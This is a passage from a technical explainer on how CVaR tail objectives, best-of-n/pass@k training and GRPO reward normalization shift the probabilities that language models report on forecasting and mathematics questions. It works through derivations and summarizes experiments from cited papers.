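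The model reports moderate beliefs truthfully and caps its reports for confident ones. At a belief of 0.6, an honest report earns a mediocre score even when the likelier outcome occurs, so both possible scores are in the tail, and averaging over both favors honesty. At a belief of 0.99, an honest report scores above the threshold whenever the likelier outcome occurs, so only the rare misses count. The objective then favors lowering the report to improve the score on misses, until the score for the likelier outcome falls to the threshold.

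The adversary's limits determine the cap. He can multiply the probability of any outcome of any question by up to 1/α, as long as the total over the pool stays at 1. For a moderate question he multiplies both outcomes by 1/α, which leaves their odds unchanged. For a confident question he multiplies the miss by 1/α, giving it a weight of (1−p)/α. The model's best report is c only if this is a share 1−c of the weight he gives the question, so the question's total weight is (1−p)/(α(1−c)). These totals must average 1 over the pool, so

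$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{1,\;\frac{1-p}{1-c}\right\}\right]=\alpha .$$

If the belief is the same for every question, this reduces to the formula for a single question. Suppose instead that the beliefs are spread evenly between one half and one. Beliefs are below the cap on a share 2c−1 of the questions, which contribute 1 each. The remaining share, 2−2c, contributes an average of one half per question. The left side adds up to c, so the cap is α.

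| Belief | Separate tail for each question, α = 0.8 | One tail over the pool, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.800 |

Taking the tail separately for each question leads to the same report for different moderate beliefs, while pooling the tail across questions has this effect on confident beliefs. Pooling would be worse for a user who wants to know which risks are negligible, because it makes a 1% risk and a 20% risk look the same.

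If beliefs are evenly spread and α is at most one half, the cap reaches one half and the model gives the same report on every question. In general, the cap reaches one half when α is at most twice the average probability of the less likely outcome. The same condition defines the flat zone for a single question, with that question's own probability of the less likely outcome in place of the average.

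The cap also depends on which other questions are in the pool. Suppose α is 0.7 and the model's belief is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.95 on the other half. The cap is then 0.875, so the model reports 0.6 and 0.875. If the share of questions at 0.6 rises to 80%, the cap falls to 0.529 and the model reports 0.529 on every question. Adding hard questions to a training set could therefore make the best report on an easy question less confident.

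The cap, like the single-question formula, is the same for every symmetric, strictly proper rule, but the model's gain from using it depends on the rule. With evenly spread beliefs, α = 0.8 and the quadratic score, the pooled CVaR is 0.793 for honest reports and 0.795 for capped ones. Noise in a short training run could easily hide a difference that small.

### Tail objectives in language-model training

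Researchers have used tail objectives to train language models, mostly to prevent rare bad outputs or to improve reasoning. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses a pooled tail. The method samples a batch of prompts, generates a completion for each, and updates the model on only the completions with the lowest returns. It starts with the full batch and gradually shrinks the selection, so the model also learns from successful examples early in training.

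The rewards measured positive sentiment or the absence of toxicity. On the most negative movie-review prompts, a GPT-2 model trained this way had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for one trained on the average reward. Chaudhary and colleagues also report that it performed better over all prompts, so focusing on the tail did not lower average performance.

That result probably wouldn't carry over to forecasting scores. A model can avoid a toxic completion by writing a different one, without giving up anything elsewhere, but a forecaster that has used all its evidence can raise its score in one outcome only by lowering it in another. Chaudhary and colleagues used tails of 0.2 to 0.4 in one comparison. If the rewards were proper scores and the beliefs were spread evenly, a model that fully optimized the pooled tail at any of those levels would answer 50% to every question.

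Liu and colleagues take a separate tail of the model's sampled completions for each prompt, then average over prompts. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. The trained model takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution when running it. The rewards come from a model of human preferences and include a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Despite the separate tails, this objective would not create the flat zone at one half if the rewards were scores on resolved questions. As under Jiang and colleagues' objective, the best constant report is the honest one (leaving the drift penalty aside). But here the model gains nothing by varying its report between attempts, because that would only make the tail worse than the average. The case is less clear if different attempts turn up different evidence, because that would be a reason for the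 reports to differ.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, group several mathematics questions into a bundle and apply their objective to the number of correct answers, since a single question earns only 0 or 1. The objective gives extra weight to the bundles with the lowest totals and ignores those with the highest. Ren and colleagues argue that this risk aversion keeps the model exploring different solutions, which is the benefit that Jiang and colleagues sought from a risk-seeking objective. The two approaches overlap because both shift weight toward questions that the model usually gets wrong.

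Two other papers address tail outcomes as part of a broader method. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) generalizes GRPO to objectives that include CVaR. *DFPO* (2026) adds a term that matches the lowest and highest quantiles of a model's predicted returns to their targets, so it acts on the value estimates that guide training.

None of these five papers uses a tail of proper scores as the training objective. Work that trains on proper scores has generally optimized the average score. For example, *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a model to state the probability that a given risk will materialize within a set period, and maximizes the expected negative Brier score. The flat zone and the cap are therefore mathematical predictions about fully optimized models, and these experiments do not test whether real training would come close to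 either.

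## Best-of-n and pass@k objectives

CVaR ignores a forecaster's better scores, while a *best-of-n* objective ignores all but the best one. A policy makes n independent attempts at the same question, and training maximizes the expected value of the highest reward among them. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the highest reward is 1 whenever any attempt succeeds. Researchers call this special case *pass@k*, with k in place of n. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

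$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has a pass@4 of 0.76.

Best-of-n objectives reward variation in scores. Suppose one policy always scores 0.75, and another scores 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.75, but the best of two attempts averages 0.75 for the first policy and 0.875 for the second. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with a policy that draws a number from a bell curve of fixed width and can only move the curve's center. The reward rises as the number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. With more attempts, the best center moves closer to 1, because many draws can exceed 1 as long as one lands just below it.

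How these objectives affect probability reports depends on whether all n attempts forecast the same event. If they do, the policy gains from extra attempts only by varying its reports, as under the objective of Jiang and colleagues. If each attempt is instead a separate answer with its own chance of being right, the same confidence can earn different scores, so the policy gains from extra attempts even if it never varies its reports.

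### A proper score as a collection of bets

The case of one shared event is easiest to solve by splitting the score into simple bets. A bet with threshold c pays 1−c if the event happens and costs c if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p expects to gain p−c from the bet, so she wants it only if c is below p. Suppose a client has one such bet for every threshold between 0 and 1, and gives the forecaster every bet whose threshold is below her report. She then gets exactly the bets she wants by reporting p.

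Sufficiently regular proper scores for yes/no events all have this form. Apart from a term that depends only on the outcome, the score for a report q is

$$\int_0^q w(c)\,(y-c)\,dc ,$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and the weight w(c) sets the size of each bet. (For the logarithmic score, the integral has to start at one half, because the score for a report of zero can be minus infinity.) The weight is G″(c), the curvature of the honest expected score. It is 2 at every threshold for the quadratic score. A report of 0.9 therefore collects 1.8 − 0.81 = 0.99 if the event happens and loses 0.81 if it doesn't, and adding the 1 that a report of zero earns in the second case gives the familiar 0.19.

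*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this representation to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credits Schervish with generalizing it in 1989. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the weight for the logarithmic score is 1/(c(1−c)), so that score weights bets near certainty most heavily. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a score is strictly proper if its weight is positive almost everywhere. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a version that needs no derivatives or continuity.

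### Several reports on one event

Suppose a policy draws n reports independently from some distribution, and only the best score counts. The highest report scores best if the event happens, and the lowest scores best if it doesn't.

Let F(c) be the probability that a single report is at or below c. When the event happens, the best score includes the winnings from the bet at c unless all n reports are at or below c, which has probability F(c)ⁿ. When the event doesn't happen, the best score includes the loss from that bet only if all n reports are above c. The bet therefore contributes, before weighting,

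$$p(1-c)\,\big[1-F(c)^n\big]-(1-p)\,c\,\big[1-F(c)\big]^n .$$

We can choose F(c) separately at each threshold. For n of at least 2, the expression is concave in F(c), and it peaks where

$$\left(\frac{F(c)}{1-F(c)}\right)^{n-1}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The F(c) that solves this rises from 0 to 1 as c does, so the separate choices fit together into a valid distribution, and no other policy can beat it. Taking logarithms shows which distribution it is:

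$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+(n-1)\,Z .$$

Here Z is a standard logistic draw, which falls below x with probability 1/(1+e^(−x)). Its distribution is symmetric around zero, and half of all draws lie between −1.1 and 1.1. The policy takes the log-odds of the belief and adds noise proportional to n−1. With one attempt there is no noise, so the report equals the belief.

The weight w(c) does not appear in the solution, so the best policy is the same for every strictly proper score, symmetric or not.

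For a belief of one half and two attempts, F(c) equals c, so the reports are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic score, the better of two such reports scores 0.833 on average. Two honest reports of one half score 0.75. Two reports that are each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss also average 0.75, because the two tosses match half the time.

With more attempts, the reports move to the extremes:

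| Attempts | Belief 0.5: reports below 0.05 | Belief 0.5: reports above 0.95 | Belief 0.9: reports below 0.05 | Belief 0.9: reports above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 15.3% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 39.6% | 39.6% | 32.4% | 47.3% |

At a belief of 0.5 and n = 8, about 79% of reports are below 0.05 or above 0.95. At a belief of 0.9, almost a third of reports are below 0.05. The median report still equals the belief for every n, because Z is as likely to be positive as negative, but the average report can differ from the belief. For a belief of 0.9 and n = 2, the average is 0.816, because the noise has more room to lower a report than to raise it.

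A client who gets only one of these reports is much worse off. With a belief of one half and n = 8, the best of the eight quadratic scores averages more than 0.99, but a single report averages about 0.54, compared with 0.75 for an honest one. When a model writes code, a user can often run tests to find which of eight attempts works. But nobody can identify the best of eight forecasts until the outcome is known, so this objective trains the model for a selection that the client cannot make.

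The reports are noisy partly because the draws are independent. If two attempts could be coordinated, one would report 0 and the other 1, and the best quadratic score would always be perfect. Independent attempts can only approximate this split by randomizing their reports.

### When only yes or no is allowed

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, study the same objective with just two possible actions. One of them pays 1 and the other 0, and the policy knows only that the better one is action 1 with probability 0.75. If x is the probability of choosing action 1, the expected best result for a general belief p is

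$$p\,[1-(1-x)^n]+(1-p)\,[1-x^n].$$

With a single attempt, the policy should always choose action 1. Nishimori and colleagues show that it should mix the two actions from two attempts on, and that the mixing increases with n. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact frequency:

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(n-1)} .$$

| Attempts | Frequency of action 1 at belief 0.75 |
|---|---|
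| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 5 | 0.568 |

With two attempts, the frequency equals the belief. As n grows, the frequency moves toward one half, because even a rare choice is almost certain to come up at least once in many attempts, so there is little reason to favor the likelier side. When the policy may report any probability, the share of its reports above one half equals this same frequency.

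The formula is tempering with power 1/(n−1), but it applies to how often the model says yes, whereas risk aversion tempers the probability a forecaster states. At n = 3, a model with a belief of 0.7 says yes on 60.4% of its attempts, while a risk-averse forecaster with the same belief and ab = 1 reports 0.604 every time. An evaluator who averaged the model's answers would see shading, although each answer expresses certainty.

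Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, found a similar effect in models that predict where vehicles and pedestrians will go. The loss they studied counts only the closest of N predictions. They proved that a model trained with this loss learns a density approximately proportional to the square root of the true one, and they confirmed this on simulated and real data. When the outcome is a single number and the model places its predictions with density f, the typical distance from the outcome to the nearest prediction is proportional to 1/f. Minimizing the average of 1/f under the true density makes f proportional to that density's square root.

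Spreading probability across actions helps only while the policy cannot distinguish which action is better. When Nishimori and colleagues fix the rewards in advance, the best policy always takes the better action, regardless of the number of attempts. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (2026) states the corresponding assumption that when an option is drawn twice, both draws share one sampled value, so repeating it gains nothing. For a forecasting model, p is therefore the frequency of "yes" among questions it cannot distinguish. If the model trains on the same questions often enough to memorize the answers, p goes to 0 or 1 and the spread disappears.

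Nishimori and colleagues also extend the objective to a fractional number of attempts. In their tests on simplified video games, training worked best with about 1.2 to 1.4 attempts. The formula for reports still applies, and reports in that range of attempts would be far less noisy. At 1.3 attempts and a belief of one half, 89% of reports would lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Several answers, each with its own confidence

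Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem n times and states the same confidence q with each answer. Each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others.

With the quadratic score alone, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one if q is above one half. The highest of the n scores then comes from a correct answer unless all n are wrong, so the model is in effect forecasting whether at least one answer will be right. Its best report in this range is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, provided that number is above one half. If q is below one half, wrong answers score higher, so the highest score comes from a wrong answer unless all n are right, and the best report is pⁿ.

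The model should take whichever of these reports is closer to certainty, since the expected quadratic score of a well-matched report rises with its distance from one half. For a belief above one half this is the high one, so

$$q=\begin{cases}1-(1-p)^n & \text{if } p>\tfrac12,\\[2pt] p^n & \text{if } p<\tfrac12 .\end{cases}$$

The two reports tie at p = ½. The argument depends only on the order of the scores and the symmetry of the rule, so it holds for every symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule.

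If the reward adds correctness to the score, as Damani and colleagues' reward does, low confidence loses its advantage. The highest of the n rewards then comes from a right answer whenever there is one. For every belief p, the best single confidence to report on all n answers is therefore 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, the model's pass@n rate.

| Belief | Report, quadratic score alone, n = 4 | Report, correctness plus quadratic, n = 4 |
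|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.344 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.760 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 or 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.6 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

At p = 0.6, all four answers are wrong with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, so the optimal report under either reward is 1 − 0.0256 = 0.9744. Under the combined reward, the best attempt's average reward is 0.949 with that report and 0.809 with an honest report of 0.6.

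At p = 0.3, the best report is below p under the quadratic score alone and above p under the combined reward. All four answers are right with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, and at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599. Under the quadratic score alone, reporting 0.0081 earns 0.992, honestly reporting 0.3 earns 0.907 and reporting 0.7599 earns 0.818. Under the combined reward, 0.7599 is best.

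So the combined reward leads the model to report the probability that at least one of four answers is right, rather than the probability that a single answer is right. A report of 76% is accurate for a user who runs the model four times and can reliably check the answers, but it badly misleads a user who runs it once and gets an answer that is right 30% of the time. CVaR distorts the single-answer probability in the other direction, by overstating the chance of failure.

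The model can do slightly better by varying its stated confidence than by stating the same one every time. Applying the threshold bets to the combined reward shows that the best policy spreads its confidences between p and 1. For p = 0.6 and two attempts, this policy raises the expected best reward from 0.706 to 0.718, and half of its stated confidences are above 0.84, the pass@2 rate.

Independence is a stronger assumption. Suppose the model cannot distinguish two kinds of problem, one it always solves and one it solves 20% of the time. If they are equally common, its average accuracy is 0.6, but its average pass@4 is only 0.795, because repeated attempts help with just one kind. The best common confidence under the combined reward is then 0.795 instead of 0.974. In the extreme case where the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong together, extra attempts don't raise the chance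 of success. The model can then gain from them only by varying its reports, as it does for a shared event.

### How training credits the best attempt

A trainer might try to implement these objectives by giving every attempt in a group the group's best reward. This has no effect with standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, leaving zero for every attempt when the rewards are all the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for rewards that depend on the rest of the group, and concludes that GRPO gets no training signal from pass@k when every attempt gets credit for it.

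Walder and Karkhanis avoid the problem by crediting each attempt with what it adds. For every subset of k attempts that includes it, they subtract the best reward among the other attempts from the best reward in the subset, then average the differences. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, sample more than k attempts and form many groups of k from them. Each member of a group receives the group's best reward, and these rewards can differ between groups, so they can be compared. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes simpler schemes that reward only the best completion, after subtracting either the group's mean reward or the second-best reward.

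When all attempts forecast the same event and each is credited for what it adds, only reports that were the most extreme in the right direction within some subset of the attempts would earn credit. This makes the attempts resemble forecasters in a contest.

### What pass@k training has changed

Walder and Karkhanis of Google DeepMind trained two open models with 16 attempts per problem. They used mathematics problems, programming tasks rewarded by the share of tests passed, and an easy subset of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Chen, Qin and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on logic and arithmetic puzzles. The table compares training for one attempt with training for several. For Walder and Karkhanis's models, "several" means k = 8 in training and 16 attempts in testing.

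| Model and task | Trained for one attempt: pass@1 | Same model: several attempts | Trained for several attempts: pass@1 | Same model: several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 42.6% | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4% | 72.8% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, visual puzzles | 2.0% | 8.2% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
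| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 12.9% | 21.3% | 17.9% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | 45.2% | 56.0% | 44.5% | 57.4% |

In every row, training for several attempts raised the success rate over several attempts. It lowered the single-attempt rate in four of the six rows. The two exceptions are hard tasks on which ordinary training made little progress, so the extra exploration probably mattered more there than the change in the best policy.

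*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why single-attempt accuracy can fall under pass@k training. On any one problem, pass@1 and pass@k both rise with the chance of success, p, so raising one raises the other. But pass@k training multiplies each problem's learning signal by k(1−p)^(k−1). At k = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and less than one millionth for a problem it solves 90% of the time. If an update helps on the hard problem but hurts on the easy one, pass@k training still favors it, which can lower average pass@1.

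The loss in single-attempt performance need not be permanent. When Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, it kept its advantage when given several attempts and did no worse on single attempts. Chen, Qin and colleagues followed pass@k training with ordinary training and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 17.9% to 30.8%. They list no comparison model that had two rounds of ordinary training, so some of that gain may come from the longer training. If the rewards were proper scores, switching to k = 1 would also make the honest report optimal again.

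Walder and Karkhanis also found that the model's outputs were more varied, as measured by entropy, with larger k. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that entropy fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed high under pass@k training, where the model's wrong answers were also more varied. These results fit the prediction that the objective favors spread, but they concern the variety of answers, not stated probabilities.

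The closest evidence on probabilities comes from supervised training. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic loss to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer 12,000 mathematics problems without written reasoning. Over four passes through the data, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model put increasing probability on its most likely answer, which was often wrong.

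They replaced the loss with the negative logarithm of the chance that the correct answer appears at least once in N samples. Once the model gives the correct answer a probability much above 1/N, raising it further reduces this loss by almost nothing. Models trained with larger N put less probability on their most likely answer, as they had predicted from bounds on the best policy. With only two possible answers, their upper bound equals the yes/no frequency derived above. In a version with written reasoning and N = 64, the new loss lowered single-attempt accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8% and raised success over 64 attempts from 60.9% to 64.3%.

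"Confidence" in that paper means the probability that the model samples a given answer. A model could sample an answer 10% of the time and still state, correctly, that it is 60% sure of it. The derivations for separate answers concern this stated confidence, but none of these three experiments included it in the reward. Their main results cover success rates, sampling probabilities and variety, so they do not show whether stated confidence rises toward the pass@n rate. A direct test would train one model on the combined reward with n = 1 and another with n = 4, then compare their stated confidences on problems that each solves about 30% of the time.

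Such a test should separate overconfidence from other errors. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration error can fall during training simply because accuracy improves. It therefore also reports *positive calibration error*, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The error predicted under the combined reward is entirely overconfidence, because the pass@n rate is never below the single-attempt rate.

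Varied reports may be harder to produce, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the number of different confidences a model stated across attempts at the same question stayed low throughout standard training. A preliminary round of supervised training on confidence statements doubled that number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming problems, stated confidences clustered on the same few values for right and wrong answers, even when the reward included calibration. A model whose confidences vary this little at the start might never reach the logistic spread under a best-of-n objective. It could still learn to state its pass@n rate, which takes only one number for each level of difficulty.

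## Dividing rewards by their spread within a group

A best-of-n objective favors extreme reports by design. Standard GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) can favor them by accident, even when the trainer rewards every attempt with its own proper score. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model makes n attempts, each ending in a report.
2. The trainer scores each report against the outcome.
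3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score.
4. The trainer divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely.

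Suppose four attempts at a question give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the reward is the quadratic score, and 70% of similar questions resolve yes. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.057 if the question resolves yes and 0.168 if it resolves no.

| Report | Score minus mean, event happens | Score minus mean, event doesn't happen | Average without dividing | Average after dividing |
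|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Dividing by the spread changes the report with the highest average advantage from the honest 0.7 to 0.9, and training then slightly discourages 0.7.

### Subtracting the mean

The other attempts' scores do not depend on what this attempt reports, so subtracting their mean can't change which report is best. The group mean also includes the attempt's own score, with weight 1/n. This multiplies every expected advantage by 1 − 1/n, which makes the updates smaller but doesn't change their direction. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove this for yes/no questions, and Ye and colleagues prove it for any number of outcomes.

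The same method works for payments to people. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster her score minus the average of the others' scores, and honest reporting remains optimal. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that dividing each score by the sum of everyone's scores does not preserve honesty, because the sum can differ between outcomes. The sum tends to be larger when the likelier outcome occurs, so the division reduces payments for that outcome and forecasters shift their reports toward the less likely one. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts reports for a similar reason, but usually toward the likelier outcome.

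### How the division reweights outcomes

All attempts in a group answer the same question and are scored against the same outcome. For that question alone, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes only the size of the update. But the model also trains on questions that look the same to it and resolve the other way, and their groups have a different standard deviation.

Let s₁(q) and s₀(q) be the scores for a report of q when the event happens and when it doesn't. Let μ₁, μ₀ and σ₁, σ₀ be the means and standard deviations of those scores over the model's reports. Bereket and Leskovec show that in a large group, leaving out the small constant, the expected advantage of reporting q is approximately

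$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,[s_1(q)-\mu_1]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,[s_0(q)-\mu_0].$$

Dividing by σ weights each outcome's probability by 1/σ, much as marginal utility did for a risk-averse forecaster, though no utility function is involved. The report with the highest expected advantage is the effective probability, whose odds are p/(1−p) times σ₀/σ₁. In the example, σ₀ is almost three times σ₁, so a belief of 0.7 becomes an effective probability of about 0.87.

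### Why reports run to the extremes

The standard deviations depend on the model's current reports, so the effective probability changes during training. Suppose the reports cluster around some q, with a small standard deviation δ. Near q, a report's score changes with the report at a rate of (1−q)G″(q) if the event happens and −qG″(q) if it doesn't, where G is again the curve of honest expected scores. The scores' standard deviations are therefore about (1−q)G″(q)δ and qG″(q)δ. Their ratio is (1−q) to q for every smooth, strictly proper score.

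A slightly higher report then raises the expected advantage at a rate of

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)\,G''(q)}{(1-q)\,G''(q)\,\delta}-\frac{(1-p)\,q\,G''(q)}{q\,G''(q)\,\delta}=\frac{2p-1}{\delta}.$$

Without the division, this rate would be (p−q)G″(q), which is zero at the honest report, q = p. With the division, both q and the scoring rule drop out of the numerator. Wherever the cluster is, a higher report is therefore always better if p is above one half, and a lower report is always better if p is below one half. The model has the same incentive as the forecaster in the first section who claimed certainty because her client paid her the probability she had given to the actual outcome.

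The odds of the effective probability equal the odds of the belief times the odds of the current report. With a belief of 0.7 and reports clustered at 0.5, the effective probability is 0.7. If the reports then move to 0.7, the effective probability rises to 0.845, and then to 0.927 and 0.967 as the reports keep following it. A belief of 0.51 also drives reports toward 1, but its push is only a twentieth as strong.

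An untrained model whose reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would not show the distortion at first, because the two standard deviations are equal. Bereket and Leskovec simulated the advantages for a belief of 0.7. When reports were evenly spread, dividing by the standard deviation left their ranking nearly correct. When reports had concentrated around 0.7, it overstated the advantage of higher reports, and the overstatement grew once the reports became overconfident. A model's calibration could therefore improve early in training and then worsen.

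The analysis so far assumes that the attempts in a group share one outcome. Suppose instead that each attempt gives its own answer to a mathematics problem and is right with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt earns the reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness plus a quadratic score. A large group then contains right and wrong answers in nearly fixed proportions, so the standard deviation of its rewards is nearly constant and dividing by it changes little.

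The problem returns in a group of two. If both answers are right, which happens with probability p², the one with higher confidence gets the larger reward. If both are wrong, which happens with probability (1−p)², the one with lower confidence does. If only one is right, it gets the larger reward regardless of the confidences. The net push toward higher confidence is p² − (1−p)², which is again 2p − 1.

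### The small constant in the denominator

The constant, ε, can stop the runaway if the reports bunch tightly enough. When both standard deviations are far below ε, the divisor is about ε for either outcome, and the incentive to report honestly returns. With the constant included, the push is zero where

$$q-p=(2p-1)\,q(1-q)\,\frac{G''(q)\,\delta}{\epsilon}.$$

Under the quadratic score, where G″ is 2, a model with a belief of 0.7 settles at a report of 0.708 when δ is 0.05ε, 0.771 when δ is 0.5ε, and 0.937 when δ is 5ε.

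In practice, the constant is usually too small to help. Ye and colleagues used one millionth when they tested the division. If a model reports whole percentages and one of 16 attempts differs from the rest by a single point, the reports already have a standard deviation of 0.0024. That attempt's advantage is then almost exactly √15, or 3.9, if it scores higher than the others, and −3.9 if it scores lower. A difference of 20 points would give the same advantage. If all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether or not the shared report is honest.

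As a trainer increases the constant ε, the procedure approaches GRPO without the division, apart from a fixed rescaling of the rewards.

### Experiments on yes/no questions

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the division in a simulation. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1. They then trained a minimal model, with the logarithmic score as the reward, to choose one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to report 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half.

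For their second test, they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether suppressing a given gene with the gene-editing tool CRISPR would strongly affect a specified pattern of gene activity in cells. The model answered each question four times, in whole percentages, and its reward was again the logarithmic score. The test questions covered genes whose suppression had not appeared in training.

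| Test | Division | Calibration error | Ranking (AUROC) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | No | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR | Yes | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CRISPR | No | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher report than a randomly chosen "no" question, counting ties as half. AUROC falls because near-certain reports no longer distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% one. Accuracy barely changes, since it depends only on which side of one half the report falls, so a team that tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

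The error in the simulation is close to what we would expect if reports run away to the extremes. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above one half average 0.75. Reporting 0.99 for all of them overstates the rate by 0.24 on average, and reporting 0.01 for the others understates it by the same amount.

Two other training methods, neither of which divides by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated models in both tests. One subtracts the mean of the other attempts' scores, and the other subtracts a learned prediction of the score. The researchers also found that *clipping*, a common limit on how far one batch can move the model, did not cause the error. In the simulation, standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.239 with or without clipping.

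The CRISPR comparison in the table favors the model without division, because the researchers chose the training step at which that model did best on validation questions. They took the model with division from the same step, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier, to see how standard GRPO behaved as training continued. Stopping standard GRPO earlier might have given a smaller error.

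Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, objecting that it makes the size of each update depend on which reports happen to be in the group. They trained no model with the division, so their results cannot show how much difference it would have made.

### Many outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. They show that in a large group, the average update points the same way as an update without division for a model whose belief is

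$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome k occurs. If every outcome has positive probability, this equals the true belief only when all the standard deviations are equal. It also changes whenever the model's reports do, so training does not maximize any single objective based on it.

The division sharpens the target when likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, and can flatten it when they have larger ones. Suppose the belief over three outcomes is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward is the logarithmic score. Half the attempts report 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, and the other half report 0.26, 0.52 and 0.22. The two reports differ by the largest ratio on the first outcome, so its score has the largest standard deviation. The target becomes 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22.

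Flattening can also happen on yes/no questions. If the belief is 0.7 but the reports cluster around 0.3, the effective probability is 0.5. On these questions the flattening is temporary, because the reports keep rising past 0.5.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that searched for its own evidence. They trained the model with and without the division for each of two rewards, the quadratic score and the logarithmic score. Most of the 230 test events had more than two possible outcomes. The Brier loss here runs from 0 to 2 and equals twice the shortfall from a perfect quadratic score.

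| | Quadratic reward, division | Quadratic reward, no division | Logarithmic reward, division | Logarithmic reward, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Unusable forecasts, out of 3,188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

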